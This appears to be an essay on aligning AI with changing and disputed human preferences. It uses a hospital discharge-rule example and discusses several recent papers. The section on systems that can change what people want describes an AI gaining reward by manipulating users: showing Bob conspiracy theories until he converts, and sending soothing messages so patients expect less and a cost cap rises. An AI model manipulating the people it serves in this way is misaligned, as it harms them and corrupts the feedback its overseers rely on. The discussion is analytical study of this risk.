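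Suppose one hospital rule has a 58% cap, and another has a 50% cap and gives each patient a named clinician to question. A manager who considers only money prefers the 58% rule. After a meeting she also considers whether patients have someone to ask, and if this matters more to her than the extra saving, she switches to the 50% rule. A record of her reasons would show when to consult her again. For example, if a new law gave every patient a named clinician, the 50% rule would lose its advantage and she would go back to the 58% rule.

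The model's drawback is that it requires people's real reasons. An organiser would have to ask for them, and a manager may give a reason that sounds better than her real one.

Neither the graph nor this model distinguishes the audit from the lawsuit, because each represents both as facts about what a loose rule will cost the hospital. Someone would have to label each fact to show whether it depends on another party's choice, which is how Elster distinguished threats from warnings.

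Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2025), in *Questions as cognitive filters*, model deliberation as deciding which questions matter. They describe each person by the distinctions between outcomes that the person considers relevant. Suppose a rule can be cheap or expensive and can provide a named clinician or not, and that the managers notice only cost while the patients notice only the clinician. If the group keeps every distinction that either side makes, it can tell all four possible rules apart. If it keeps only the distinctions that both sides make, it has none left, and all four rules count as the same. Drafters who keep only common ground can therefore lose the subject of the dispute.

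### When the system can change what people want

A rule that follows people's changing preferences gives the system an incentive to change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show this with the example of Bob, who at first does not want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each later one at +100. His ratings add up to 0 over two steps and 100 over three, so a system that maximises their total over three or more steps will convert him.

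Judging everything by Bob's original preferences stops the conversion but creates another problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the designers record his preferences, the system will keep showing them to him forever and have no reason to help him change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count when preferences change. Each one either could lead to influence that people would not want or was so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many settings.

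Their mathematics does not determine whether an influence is legitimate. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with exercise classes that Bob dreads at first and later loves, the numbers would stay the same, although many people would approve of the influence.

Suppose the hospital's system writes the messages that patients receive after discharge, and the hospital recalculates the cap every year from a patient survey. Soothing messages persuade patients to expect less, and the cap rises from 58% to 67%, as if they had always expected little. The patients' score rises from 0.67 to 0.80, so they appear happier in the survey, but by their original preferences it has fallen to 0.55. This can happen without the system intending it, as long as developers reward it for savings over a long enough period.

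A hospital could limit the danger by giving someone else control of the messages and the survey. It could also reward the system only for results before the next review, which would reduce its incentive to influence the renewal. Carroll and colleagues consider a shorter horizon useful but imperfect, because it can create other incentives to influence people.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also proposes limiting how far a system may move people's preferences, both in total and in any one step. The measure is the gap between their preferences under the system and under a chosen baseline, much as Deliberative Polls compare participants with a control group. These limits would catch the soothing messages. But the 2023 forum moved Brazilian opinion on the secret use of conversations by 1.15 points on a ten-point scale, so a limit of one point would also have stopped an AI moderator from running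 it. Such limits apply equally to changes caused by good arguments and by manipulation.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want. The warning is more telling because the paper defends personalised systems. Goodin's laundering removes selfish demands before they count, whereas laundering in the paper's sense turns a company's demand into the user's own wish, which a survey would record as consent.

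Freezing preferences is not a safe alternative. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system tied closely to its users' past preferences will fit a changing society less and less well. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 had built a powerful AI with their values. She proposes a jury of models, each representing one person, that votes on a system's possible answers. Developers periodically question a small new group of people and add models of them to the jury.

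New jurors are easy to create because each is a different mixture of a few shared components, which the developers learn only once. If people began to care about something the components do not represent, new jurors could not express it. Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, not on a real change of opinion. The method also responds only after values have shifted, regardless of the cause, so a jury drawn from the soothed patients would vote for the higher cap.

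### When a fixed text is enough

Engineers have good reasons to dislike specifications that include justifications and review clauses. A verifier needs a fixed text, because nobody can prove compliance with a rule that is still under discussion. A safety rule also has to stay in force when someone has a clever argument against it, and AI systems are becoming good at producing such arguments. If a company could reopen a rule whenever it found a new reason, it would keep coming up with reasons to reopen it.

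Only people should use the reasons, and only at scheduled reviews. Between reviews, the system would obey the formula and could not appeal to the graph. This keeps the formula fixed for as long as the proof requires, but it does not protect people from persuasive systems during reviews.

Critics of deliberation can also say that some harms need no discussion. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a system that refuses to make DNA sequences usable in dangerous pathogens. Almost everyone already wants this, so a vote, a bargain and an argument would all produce the same prohibition. When people already agree, a vote is quick and leaves little out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls disagreement about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable" and notes that institutions commonly manage it by voting.

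People who agree on a harm may still disagree on the limit. The disagreement doesn't matter if the system can meet the strictest limit anyone demands, with trade-offs the others accept. Suppose people's limits on the yearly chance of a disaster range from one in a million to one in a billion. If engineers can prove that the chance is below one in ten billion, every limit is met, and nobody needs to explain their number.

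*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) turns this into a procedure. The procedure asks each stakeholder only whether a proposed deployment is acceptable, and searches for one that everyone accepts, or for proof that none exists. It can also mix deployments. Suppose the hospital needs a utility of at least 0.5 and the patients need 0.6, but the software offers only a 30% or an 80% cap. The hospital rejects the first, which gives it 0.3, and the patients reject the second, which gives them 0.36. Using each cap half the time gives the hospital 0.55 and the patients 0.635, so both accept. If the patients insisted on 0.8, the procedure would report that no mixture works, and agreement would require somebody to change their mind or give way.

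AI risk limits are often contested in this sense. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) says that, unlike nuclear energy, AI has no risk tolerance that society has accepted, so developers can claim to be safe by standards nobody can check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the leading companies decide what is acceptable mostly by what their models can do, and often leave out the safety margins that regulators, including the drafters of the EU code, ask for. People can also dispute how large a margin should be. If the hospital's injury estimate could be too low by a factor of three, the measured rate would have to be below one in 30,000 to keep the true rate below one in 10,000, and a more cautious patient could ask for a factor of ten.

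People also disagree about which kind of risk to limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* describes the engineer Chauncey Starr's distinction between risk to society and risk to the individual, two risks that often conflict. Suppose a tenth of the hospital's patients are elderly, and their chance of serious injury from each unreviewed decision is one in 1,250, compared with one in 45,000 for everyone else. The average is exactly one in 10,000, so a verifier would certify the system even though elderly patients face 36 times the risk of the others.

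A vote on the limit would probably not help older patients, since nine patients in ten gain from shorter queues at little risk. Bargaining probably would not help them either, because they have no overtime to refuse as leverage. They can ask the other patients whether they would accept the limit if they were old, and a specification written after that conversation might contain a separate limit for each age group.
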